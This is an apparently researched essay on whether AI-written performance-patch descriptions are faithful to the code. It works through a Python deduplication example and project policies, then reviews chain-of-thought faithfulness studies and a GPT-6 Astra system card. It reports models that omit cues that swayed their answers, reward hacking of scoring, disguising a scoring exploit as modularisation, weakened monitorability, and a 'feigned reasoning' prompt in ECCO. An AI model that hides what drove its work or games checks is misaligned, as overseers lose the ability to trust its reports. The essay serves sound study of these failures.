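# Do the explanations attached to AI-written performance patches match what the code does?

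## What an explanation of a performance patch claims

A performance patch is a source code change meant to reduce the resources a program uses, usually time or memory, without changing its results. In open-source projects, the author usually submits the patch as a pull request (PR) with a title and a description. Other people review it, and someone with permission merges it into the shared code or rejects it. Until a few years ago, the author was a person. Now coding agents, which are language models that can search a code base, edit files and run commands, also submit performance PRs, writing both the code and the descriptions.

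The reviewer of a bug fix can rely on a test that fails on the old code (the base) and passes on the new code (the head). A performance patch has no such test, because its base already returned the right answers. The tests pass before and after, even if the patch makes the program slower. Reading the code doesn't help much, because an optimisation can have effects far from the lines it touches and can depend on assumptions about inputs and hardware, as Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* Faster code is also often harder to read. In *SysLLMatic*, Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2025) describe optimisation as rewriting a program so that it does the same thing, often putting run time ahead of readability. The reviewer therefore needs the author to explain what changed, why the answers are still right and why the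 program is faster.

### A worked example

An invented case is enough to show what such a text contains. A nightly job imports customer records, and part of its work is to remove repeated names from lists. The base does this by scanning:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

For each item, Python compares the item with the entries of `result` one after another until it finds a match or runs out. The head adds a hash set, a structure that computes from each value where to store it, and so can usually find a value without looking through the others:

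```python
def unique(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

A good explanation of this patch might read:

> `unique()` now looks up each item in a hash set instead of comparing it with every item kept so far. Items keep their order of first appearance but must now be hashable. The only caller, the customer import, passes strings. On the import benchmark (50,000 lists of 100 different names, median of 20 runs), time in `unique()` fell from 4.0 s to 0.8 s and the whole import from 10.0 s to 6.8 s. The gain comes from dropping the scan, whose total time grows with the square of the list's length. Each call needs extra memory for the set. I ran the test suite and compared the old and new functions on 1,000 random lists of strings.

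### Five claims, and what makes each one false

The opening sentences are the change claim, which states what the patch alters in the code. If the author had wrongly written that `unique()` now sorts the list and drops equal neighbours, a reviewer could refute it in a minute from the diff, the line-by-line comparison of base and head. Omissions are harder to catch. If the same patch also made the import write its database rows in batches, the description "only `unique()` changes" would be false. It would also mislead the reviewer about the rest of the explanation, because some of the measured gain would come from the batching.

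The correctness claim is that the program still gives the right results. A false version is "the function returns the same result for every list". The base turns `[[1], [1]]` into `[[1]]`, but the head stops with an error because a Python set can't contain a list. This input refutes the claim, but the project's tests would all pass if they used only names. The input doesn't refute the good explanation, because its author stated the condition (items must be hashable) and named the caller that meets it.

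A speed claim needs an amount and a workload, the inputs and conditions under which someone measured. The good explanation has two amounts. The function became 5 times faster (4.0/0.8) and the import about 1.47 times faster (10.0/6.8). "The import is now five times faster" is false, and it is an easy mistake to make, because the author really did see a factor of five. Amdahl's law connects the two figures. Let the original run time be 1, and let a share p of it go to the part that the patch makes s times faster. That part now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1−p, and the total speed-up is

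1 / ((1−p) + p/s).

Here `unique()` took 4 of the 10 seconds, so p = 0.4. With s = 5, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47. Even if `unique()` took no time, the import would still take 6 seconds, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the patch changes nothing else, a reviewer who knows p can reject a claim of a larger speed-up for the whole import by arithmetic alone.

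The workload matters as much as the amount. If the lists of 100 held only three different names, the base would never scan more than three entries, and the set could take more time than it saved. Without a description of the lists, the claim "`unique()` is five times faster" is therefore true for some users and false for others. The comparison matters too. The Go programming language's developers have a rule, given in the Go Wiki's *PerformanceMonitoring*, never to report a performance number except relative to a baseline. A speed claim is false if running base and head on the stated workload gives a ratio that differs from the stated one by more than measurement noise.

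The mechanism claim is about which change produced the gain, and how. For this patch the author appeals to asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of operations grows with the input size n. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is a constant c such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n above some size. With n different names, the base makes 0 comparisons for the first name, 1 for the second, and so on up to n−1 for the last. The total is n(n−1)/2, which is O(n²), or 4,950 comparisons for 100 names and 49,995,000 for 10,000. The head does one lookup per name, which is O(n) as long as the hash function spreads the names well.

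Replacing O(n²) code with a better algorithm is a standard optimisation, and *SysLLMatic* includes it in a catalogue of 43 patterns. The example there replaces bubble sort with quicksort, which shows the limits of the notation, since quicksort also needs O(n²) steps on its worst inputs. So does a hash set when every value lands in the same place. The notation also drops constant factors. At 100 names, the head does about a fiftieth as many lookups as the base does comparisons, but the invented timing improves only fivefold, because a lookup takes longer than a comparison and the rest of the loop takes as long as before. Static reasoning, or arguing from reading the code, can support the mechanism claim but cannot establish the size of the speedup.

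Every figure in an explanation can be correct while its claim about the mechanism is false. The patched code here still builds the list and adds a set, so it uses more memory. The claim "The set takes less memory than the list, so more of the data fits in the processor's cache" would therefore be wrong, though it sounds expert. If the patch had also batched the database writes, the remark about O(n²), though true, might not explain why the import got faster.

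The last sentence of the explanation is the process claim, which covers what the author ran, tested or measured. It is false if nobody ran the test suite or if the author ran the benchmark fewer than 20 times. A reader can't detect this from the code, because the patch could be correct and happen to be exactly as fast as stated even if the author made up the whole process claim. A reader could detect it from a log of the commands.

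### True of the code, true of the reasoning, convincing

These tests all compare an explanation with something outside it, and more than one comparison is possible. An explanation is faithful to the code if it correctly describes what the patched program does when it runs. It is faithful to the reasoning if it correctly describes what led the model to write the patch. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true.

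Two of these words come from research on explaining neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, one component of a system makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces the accompanying text. The training pushes the text towards what people find convincing, but doesn't require it to reflect how the first component made the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when someone acts on it, and they imagine a judge reading one beside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

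They use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the model's reasoning. They had in mind models that return a label or an answer, where the reasoning is all there is to explain. A coding model also produces a program, and an explanation can be true of the program but miss how the model arrived at it. Suppose a user had commented "just use a set here" on the bug report, and the agent did so. Every sentence of the good explanation would still be true. The patch uses a set and preserves the order, the reported times are correct, and the scan's running time did grow with the square of the length. But a reader would take the remark about growth as the agent's reason for the change, when the agent followed the user's suggestion and found the justification afterwards.

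An explanation can also be faithful to the agent's reasoning but wrong about the code. An agent might reason that every caller passes strings, choose a set for that reason, and say so in the description, when a caller it overlooked passes lists. The explanation about the processor's cache is plausible but wrong about the code, and quite possibly had no part in leading the agent to the patch.

It is far easier to check whether an explanation matches the code than whether it matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of the latter, because people who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect measures instead. These rest on differing assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).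 A reviewer can check an explanation against the code directly, for example by running `unique()` to see whether it keeps the order.

An explanation that helps its readers also isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system decided.

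To decide whether to merge this one patch, a reviewer mostly needs the explanation to be faithful to the code, since the set is equally fast whoever suggested it. The agent's reasoning matters when the reviewer takes something on trust. If the agent never looked for other callers, its statement about the only caller is a guess, even if it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against all-or-nothing verdicts. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, they would rather ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful. A reviewer can judge a patch description in a similar way by checking each of the five claims. If four are true and the benchmark is invented, the description still has some value but isn't acceptable.

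### Projects that require an explanation

Maintainers asked for such texts long before agents wrote patches. The Linux kernel's guide for contributors, *Submitting patches*, requires anyone who claims an improvement in speed, memory use or binary size to include numbers that support it. Contributors must also describe drawbacks that are not obvious, because optimisations usually trade processor time, memory and readability against one another, or favour some workloads over others. They should describe the change in plain English so that the reviewer can verify that the code behaves as its author intends. In the Go project, *doc: recommend benchstat for performance commits* (Hiltner, 2018) recommends using benchstat in the messages of performance changes to show whether the difference between two sets of benchmark results is statistically significant. Secret Network's template for performance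 PRs, *Improve Performance*, has headings for the change, the quantitative benefit, possible drawbacks and the verification process, which cover most of the five claims.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* directs AI tools to the same guide, so the guide's demand for numbers also applies to an agent's optimisations. For bug fixes, it also says to state explicitly what the assistant could not build or test, giving as its reason that maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies even when a person wrote the code and a model wrote only the changelog. Under these guidelines, submitters should explain how they tested the patch and should not send a submission they cannot fully defend.

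The *AI Contribution Policy* of Apache Fory, a framework for converting data between programming languages, goes furthest in specifying what counts as evidence. For every AI-assisted PR, contributors must list the exact commands they ran and state whether each check passed. Changes to speed-critical code also need benchmark or regression evidence, and maintainers may close a PR whose performance claims nobody can reproduce. Autoware's *AI contribution policy* has a shorter version of the process claim, a statement of what the contributor checked and how.

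Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, has rules for both contributors and reviewers. Its *Contributor guide* asks for benchmark results with performance PRs, and for a gain large enough to justify the added complexity, which generally means one that exceeds the benchmark's noise and that users would notice in a real-world scenario. A large local speed-up can fail that condition because, by Amdahl's law, making a function that takes 1% of the run time five times faster makes the whole program less than 1% faster. *Reviewing Pull Requests* requires reviewers to check that the description is accurate, that the reported results are reproducible, and that the benchmark exercises the changed code. This last check is the closest that the kernel, Fory or DataFusion rules come to the mechanism claim, but none of them explicitly asks for the cause of a gain. A rule also doesn't guarantee that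 a PR will include numbers. About half of the PRs with some form of validation that Peng, Calvo and colleagues sampled across open-source projects give no performance figure.

Some of these policies are also meant to test whether a person understands the patch. Fory's maintainers require that people write the design rationale and the discussion of trade-offs themselves. The policy of LLVM, a compiler project, strongly recommends that contributors write their own PR descriptions, including the expected impact and any uncertainties. Under Apache Wayang's *AI tooling policy*, contributors should not submit code if they cannot explain why it works. An explanation can test understanding only if the contributor produces it. In a mailing-list exchange of January 2026, a maintainer complained of contributors who did not understand their generated code and, when asked for clarification, had the model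 generate more incorrect commentary. Andrew (2026) replied that the same had happened at DataFusion.

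## Experiments on whether models report what drove their answers

When a maintainer asks a coding agent why it wrote a patch a certain way, the reply is more text from the same model and may not report what led the model to the patch. Researchers have studied this problem mostly on exam questions, usually by examining the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

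In one kind of experiment, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model's answer changes from A to C, the remark probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the model's stated reasons mention it. The comment "just use a set here" on a bug report would be a similar cue. In the other kind, the experimenter edits the model's reasoning text and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text probably had little effect on it.

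Turpin, Michael and colleagues made the cue experiment well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Lanham, Chen and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), they put biased worked examples in the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave another justification without mentioning the examples.

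Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it barely lowered accuracy. The benefit of the reasoning therefore seems to come from its content, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

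On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model gains little from written reasoning when it can already do the task without it. They tested only one family of models, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the pattern holds for others. The tests by Lanham and colleagues also measure only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which can influence the answer and still omit a cue that also influenced it.

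Readers can't make up for this by judging which steps look important. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that makes a model unlearn the content of a single step and then checks whether the model's answer changes. The steps that mattered most to the answers did not seem plausible to people.

### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

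In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They attached six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Young (2026), who repeats their design on other models in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a cue had influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The texts that left the cue out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the same study's result as 1–20% of cases. If Young's figures are averages, that range can't cover every condition, because both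 figures are above 20%.

The Anthropic team also looked at reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to measure. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so if following a cue reliably earns one, a model can learn to follow the cue instead of working through the question. Young reports that when training increased the use of cues in this way, models mentioned the cues in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is a concern for anyone who reads performance patches, because developers can also reward agents for benchmark times. The comparison is limited, though, because the models in the study exploited hints attached to questions, and exploiting a benchmark through code usually takes more steps.

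Young's own experiment covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a cue as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. Five of the cues were pieces of text, and they changed 10,276 answers. Young used two automatic classifiers to measure how often the models' reasoning acknowledged these cues.

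| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

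The two classifiers disagree most about the professor cue. The keyword rules accepted any text with a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Many of the texts presumably mentioned the professor but gave a different reason for the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the influenced cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic one. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model may have changed in the meantime. A percentage from these experiments therefore means little without the wording of the cue and the instructions to the judge. The percentages also cover only the influenced answers. In about one in ten of Young's roughly 29,900 runs with a text cue,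 the cue changed the answer and the reasoning didn't acknowledge it. These experiments don't measure how often something unmentioned sways a model when nobody has planted a cue.

The text a model writes after its reasoning ends is more relevant to patch descriptions. Young searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the answer text that a user would see. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with only 28.6% of the answer texts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split over 10,506 influenced cases. Models acknowledged the cue only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. But his prompt could explain at least part of the gap, because it told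 the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to explain what had influenced it.

### Tasks that force the reasoning into the text

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that cues like these are too easy to use for the experiments to show much. A model produces each token (a word or part of one) in one pass through the network. If a note gives the answer as A, the model can use it in a single pass, and writing about it doesn't help. If the model has to work the answer out from the note, it needs to keep its intermediate results in the chain of thought, so some trace of the note should appear there.

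METR started with the clue tests in Anthropic's reports on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found a flaw in them. The tests took questions the model had got wrong, added a clue to the right answer, and counted a right answer on the second attempt as use of the clue. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions with no clue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the prompt had included a clue, those 16 could have been mistaken for concealed use of it. Anthropic's later study corrects for guessing, but METR points out that the correction doesn't account for a model that rules out an option or two before guessing.

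METR therefore replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues, some of which contain the answer outright. Others require the model to work it out, such as a fake record of a code change in which the expected answer is the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also asked the models to decode the clues and answer immediately, and counted a clue as needing reasoning if the model got it right no more than 1% of the time. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

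The result depends on what counts as faithful. Under the strict definition, the reasoning has to mention that the model used a clue, and the models were unreliable at this even on complex clues. Under the relaxed definition, the reasoning only has to show every major step in working out the clue. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that needed reasoning and found only three where the text plausibly failed the relaxed definition too. METR gives an invented example in which a model writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. The model is lying about where the numbers came from, but a reader can follow the whole calculation.

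METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, guess whether the first model had used a clue, based on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly left 96.2% of the others unflagged. Even for the simplest clues, it flagged about 99% of the runs that used them. How useful the detector is depends on how often models use clues. If 100 runs in 10,000 used one, it would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right.

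METR acknowledges weaknesses in its setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues without special prompting, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that pressed models to use them, which may also have made the models mention the clues more often. Runs with and without a clue came from different kinds of prompt, and using a clue is a contrived proxy for the behaviour a monitor would look for in practice. A monitor may also achieve a high detection rate without relying on the reasoning. In a small test in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well.

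So the two groups of results are compatible. Anthropic and Young counted how often a text acknowledges an influence that the model could use without effort, while METR counted how often the text contains the work that a task requires. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites consistent results from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which a monitor had more trouble detecting a planted answer that acted mainly on the final response than a condition that shaped the intermediate steps.

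Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these experiments. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating the chain of thought as an explanation of the model, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using the technique do so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. METR accepts that readers should not take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to monitor a model. Even this more modest position has opponents, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows.

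Omissions also occur when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases where a model took a blatantly illogical step and didn't acknowledge it. People confirmed such errors in 2 of 172 questions for DeepSeek-R1, 5 of 114 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and 13 of 69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. When both models were asked about their own confirmed cases in a separate conversation, they identified a clearly illogical step in each one. They also flagged dozens of questions where people had confirmed no such error.

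### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

METR's argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing its reasoning down, and fewer tasks require this as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, states that the model's monitorability (how well a monitor can detect what the model is doing) has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

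OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests without any pressure to evade, in which Astra performed a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had set out to exploit the scoring. The second model saw Astra's reasoning, its actions and final outputs, or both. When it saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which often leave out or weaken the evidence. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length.

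Astra's reasoning did not always report what drove its answers. On health questions that came with a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale. Turpin and colleagues had described the same pattern three years earlier. In a set of coding tasks, the models used a workaround that exploited the scoring. Astra often described it as normal code modularisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's framing as necessarily deliberate, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning.

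The final outputs are a partial exception. On the health questions and an encoded version of GPQA, Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than Sol's, which OpenAI considers a clear improvement. A model's answers can therefore mention an influence more often even as its reasoning mentions it less, and Young's low rates for answer texts may not apply to newer models.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off, a setting it has no current plans to offer to users. In this setting, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If so, some of the clues that required METR's models to reason in writing in 2025 might no longer do so. OpenAI adds that its concern rests largely on other tests,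 in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

### From the chain of thought to a patch description

Almost all these figures concern text that a patch's reviewer may never see. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning, a processed summary of that reasoning and the explanation written for a user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion, and the last may serve clarity or persuasion more than accuracy. They have evidence only for the first two. The explanation attached to a patch is the last of the four, so METR's detection rates don't apply to a reviewer who has only the PR description.

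Descriptions aren't obviously less faithful than reasoning, though. METR suggests that final outputs may look more faithful on average, because training on human ratings pushes them to be informative, but that the same training could in extreme cases teach a model to hide things in them. A PR template also includes a request for reasons, which Young's prompt didn't.

Optimising a program is also different work, because an agent usually has to read files, try changes and interpret timings. Much of that should leave traces in its reasoning or commands, but the description need not mention them. Some of what decides a patch needs no working out. An agent that follows a user's suggestion, or notices that every list in the benchmark is already sorted, can act on that information without writing about it, just as a model can with the professor's opinion.

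In the cue experiments, the model's answer was a single letter, and its text was the only account of how it got there. A patch, by contrast, is a program that anyone can run, and its description can be accurate even if it leaves out the user's comment. The Anthropic result of 25% therefore doesn't imply that about three in four patch descriptions are false. Measuring that rate requires comparing descriptions with the code.

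An explanation can also be wrong about the code even if it reflects the model's reasoning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had models look for security flaws in short programs. One model claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program allocate too little memory and overflow it. This sounds expert, but it is wrong whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Anyone could have tested the claim by running the program on such a string and watching for an overflow.

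Three other models, acting as a jury and given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the explanation. Across three tested models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For one of those models, the jury's verdicts exactly matched the human labels on 42% of the analyses, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Two people with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. The juries used only a few OpenAI models, and stronger ones may do better, but hidden reasoning did not cause their failure, because they had all the material they needed and still misjudged what the code does.

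Unfaithful reasoning is thus a reason to doubt the text, but it casts more doubt on some of the five claims than on others. It matters least for the change, correctness and speed claims, which a reviewer can test against the program. The mechanism claim needs more care. "We used a set because the scan is quadratic" can describe the program or the agent's motive, and only the description of the program can be measured. The process claim is the most open to doubt, since the finished code can't show whether it is true.

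## Experiments on whether models can explain why code is fast

Even an agent that reports its reasoning honestly may not know why its patch is faster. The speed-up depends on the code, the compiler, the processor and the workload, and the agent may not have measured any of these. The studies below test how well models can explain speed-ups, starting with cases where most of the explanation is visible in the code.

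### Describing a diff

In the easiest version of the task, researchers give a model the diff and tell it that the new code is faster. In *FasterPy* (2025), Wu, Han and colleagues did this to build a collection of advice for a system that optimises Python programs. They gathered more than 60,000 pairs of slower and faster solutions to the same programming problems from online judges, which are websites that test submitted programs and record their run times. The model Qwen-Max-0125 received the diff for each pair and wrote a summary of up to two points on how the change improves efficiency. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen summaries and judged 93 correct. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 86% and 97%.

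The readers counted a summary as correct if it captured the main strategy and the code transformation, and added nothing inconsistent with the transformation. This mostly tests the change claim, because the readers compared the summary with the diff and not with any measurement of what caused the gain. For the patch to `unique()`, the summary "replaces a repeated scan with a set lookup" would count as correct even if the set saved no time on the actual lists.

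The prompt also took the gain for granted, since it asked how the patch makes the code more efficient, not whether it does. For one of the two data sources, Wu and colleagues paired the fastest solution to each problem with every other solution, however small the gap in run time. If the gap was only noise, the model had to explain a gain that did not exist, and its summary could still pass. Timings of short programs can be very noisy. When Wu and colleagues ran the other source's benchmarking program three times on the same 752 solutions, the order from fastest to slowest in one run was unrelated to the order in the next. (The run times recorded for the pairs came from the online judges, not from that program.)

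Models also describe changes before they make them, and these descriptions are less reliable. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PatternBench, a set of 1,244 slow C functions, each paired with a hand-written version that is still faster after the compiler has optimised both. For nine models, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included a plan to use the expected optimisation and whether the code then contained it. The reasoning included this plan in 90–96% of cases. In 24–39% of those cases, depending on the model, a program that searches the code's syntax tree did not find the optimisation. When a language model judged the code instead, the failure rate was 7–28%.

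The two detectors hardly agreed on individual programs. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the model QwQ-32B, both detectors reported a failure rate of about 24%, but with a kappa of 0.08 they must mostly have flagged different programs. Lu and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory. The syntax checker also fails to recognise some valid solutions, so its failure count is probably too high. Even the lower figures are a reason for an agent to reread its diff before writing the PR description, because a description based on the plan may claim a change that the code doesn't contain.

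PatternBench's main measure is called "optimisation faithfulness", but it does not test explanations. Lu and colleagues give an attempt a score of 1 if the program returns the right results and the syntax checker finds the intended transformation, and 0 otherwise. A model that submitted the same code with a false description, or with none, would get the same score. Across models, the measure correlates strongly with speed-up (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both). So models that make the intended change more often also tend to produce faster code, but this doesn't show whether they can explain why the code is faster.

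Naming the right optimisation doesn't guarantee that a model can carry it out. Across 22 models, the average score rose from 35.5% when the prompt gave only the code to 45.6% when it named the exact transformation.

### Stating how the running time grows

Many mechanism claims are about complexity, such as "this replaces an O(n²) scan", and a reader can often check them from the code alone. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write a prose explanation of a program, followed by structured tags for its time complexity, its memory use and whether it is correct. A separate program, the verifier, supplied the true labels.

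They also trained a simple classifier to predict the verifier's labels from the model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text), averaged over the explanation. In a version with 12 kinds of label, the classifier was right 98.6% of the time on average, so the hidden states contained the correct information.

The model's prose explanations were fluent but described different algorithms from the ones in the code. For example, selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and takes O(n²) steps. The model tagged it O(n²), but its prose explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave O(n). In a controlled re-run, the prose gave the right time complexity in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the three possible classes.

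The training objective allowed this. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which in this experiment had three parts:

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

The first part falls when the model predicts the next word of the training text better, the second when the tags are right, and the third when the classifier can read the right label from the hidden states. Only the first part shapes the wording of the explanation, and the training text paired each program with a mismatched explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan concede that the prose is therefore unfaithful partly by design. The mismatched pairs may also explain why the result was worse than guessing.

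The researchers raised the third part's weight, λ_cons, from 1 to 10,000, but the prose got no better. The classifier had reached perfect accuracy during the first pass through the data. After that its loss was close to zero, so multiplying it by 10,000 made little difference. Even if some loss had remained, reducing it would have changed the hidden states without rewarding truer sentences.

The 18% figure is almost no evidence about current coding agents, because the re-run used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and an untrained copy of the same network. Both then learned from explanations that did not match the code. The result does support the narrower point that developers can't make explanations true only by rewarding a model for holding the right information internally. The reward has to depend on what the model writes, and Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest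 reinforcement learning in which a verifier scores the written claims.

### Predicting the bottleneck from source code

Complexity is only part of why code is fast. A program does arithmetic and moves data between memory and processor, and the slower of the two activities limits its speed. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

highest possible speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

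Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte it moves. Suppose a graphics processor (GPU) can do 10 trillion operations and move 1 trillion bytes per second. A program that does 2 operations per byte can't exceed 2 trillion operations per second, because it has to wait for data. It is bandwidth-bound, so a patch that only makes its arithmetic faster will help little. Above 10 operations per byte, a program is compute-bound, and a patch that only reduces the time spent moving data will help little. An explanation that attributes a bandwidth-bound program's speedup to faster arithmetic is therefore probably wrong.

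In *Can Large Language Models Predict Parallel Code Performance?*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell the two kinds apart without running the code. They profiled 340 GPU programs to get the right answers, and balanced the set so that guessing would score 50%. Each model received the source code, the run settings and the GPU's specifications. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, classified 64% correctly. Models without a reasoning stage did only slightly better than guessing, and adding two real examples to the prompt raised their scores by 1–2 percentage points.

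When Bolet and colleagues gave the models a program's arithmetic intensity and the hardware's limits as numbers, the models used the roofline to classify the program reasonably well. They had more trouble working out the intensity from the code. Splitting the task into steps may help, since in five examples the models' estimates of the operation count came within 5% of the measured count. But calculating arithmetic intensity also requires the number of bytes moved, which depends partly on what the processor's caches hold.

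These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. They also weren't asked to explain a patch. But the question had only two possible answers, and an explanation of why code is fast usually has to be more specific. An agent that has only read the code should therefore present its account of a hardware bottleneck as a hypothesis.

### Letting other models judge the explanation

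People can check 100 summaries by hand, but larger experiments often use language models as judges. In *ECCO*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to judge explanations of compiler optimisation. A compiler improves a program in a series of passes, each making one kind of change, such as moving a calculation out of a loop. The result depends on which passes run and in what order. Pan and colleagues trained models to choose the sequence and explain the choice.

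They first had to find out which passes mattered. Starting from good sequences found by an automatic search, they removed one pass at a time and kept the shorter sequence if the estimated number of processor cycles did not rise. This cut the average length from 18.5 passes to 4.5. An explanation that credited every pass in the original sequence with part of the gain would have been mostly wrong, even though all the passes had run and the program was faster. An explanation of a patch with many edits could likewise credit edits that did not help.

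Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote an explanation for each shortened sequence. It saw what each pass had done but was instructed to present these results as predictions from 56 counts that describe the original program, such as the number of branches. The prompt's term for this is "feigned reasoning". The explanations could match the code, but they were designed to misrepresent how the model had reached its conclusions. Smaller models learned from them to choose and explain passes for new programs using only the 56 counts.

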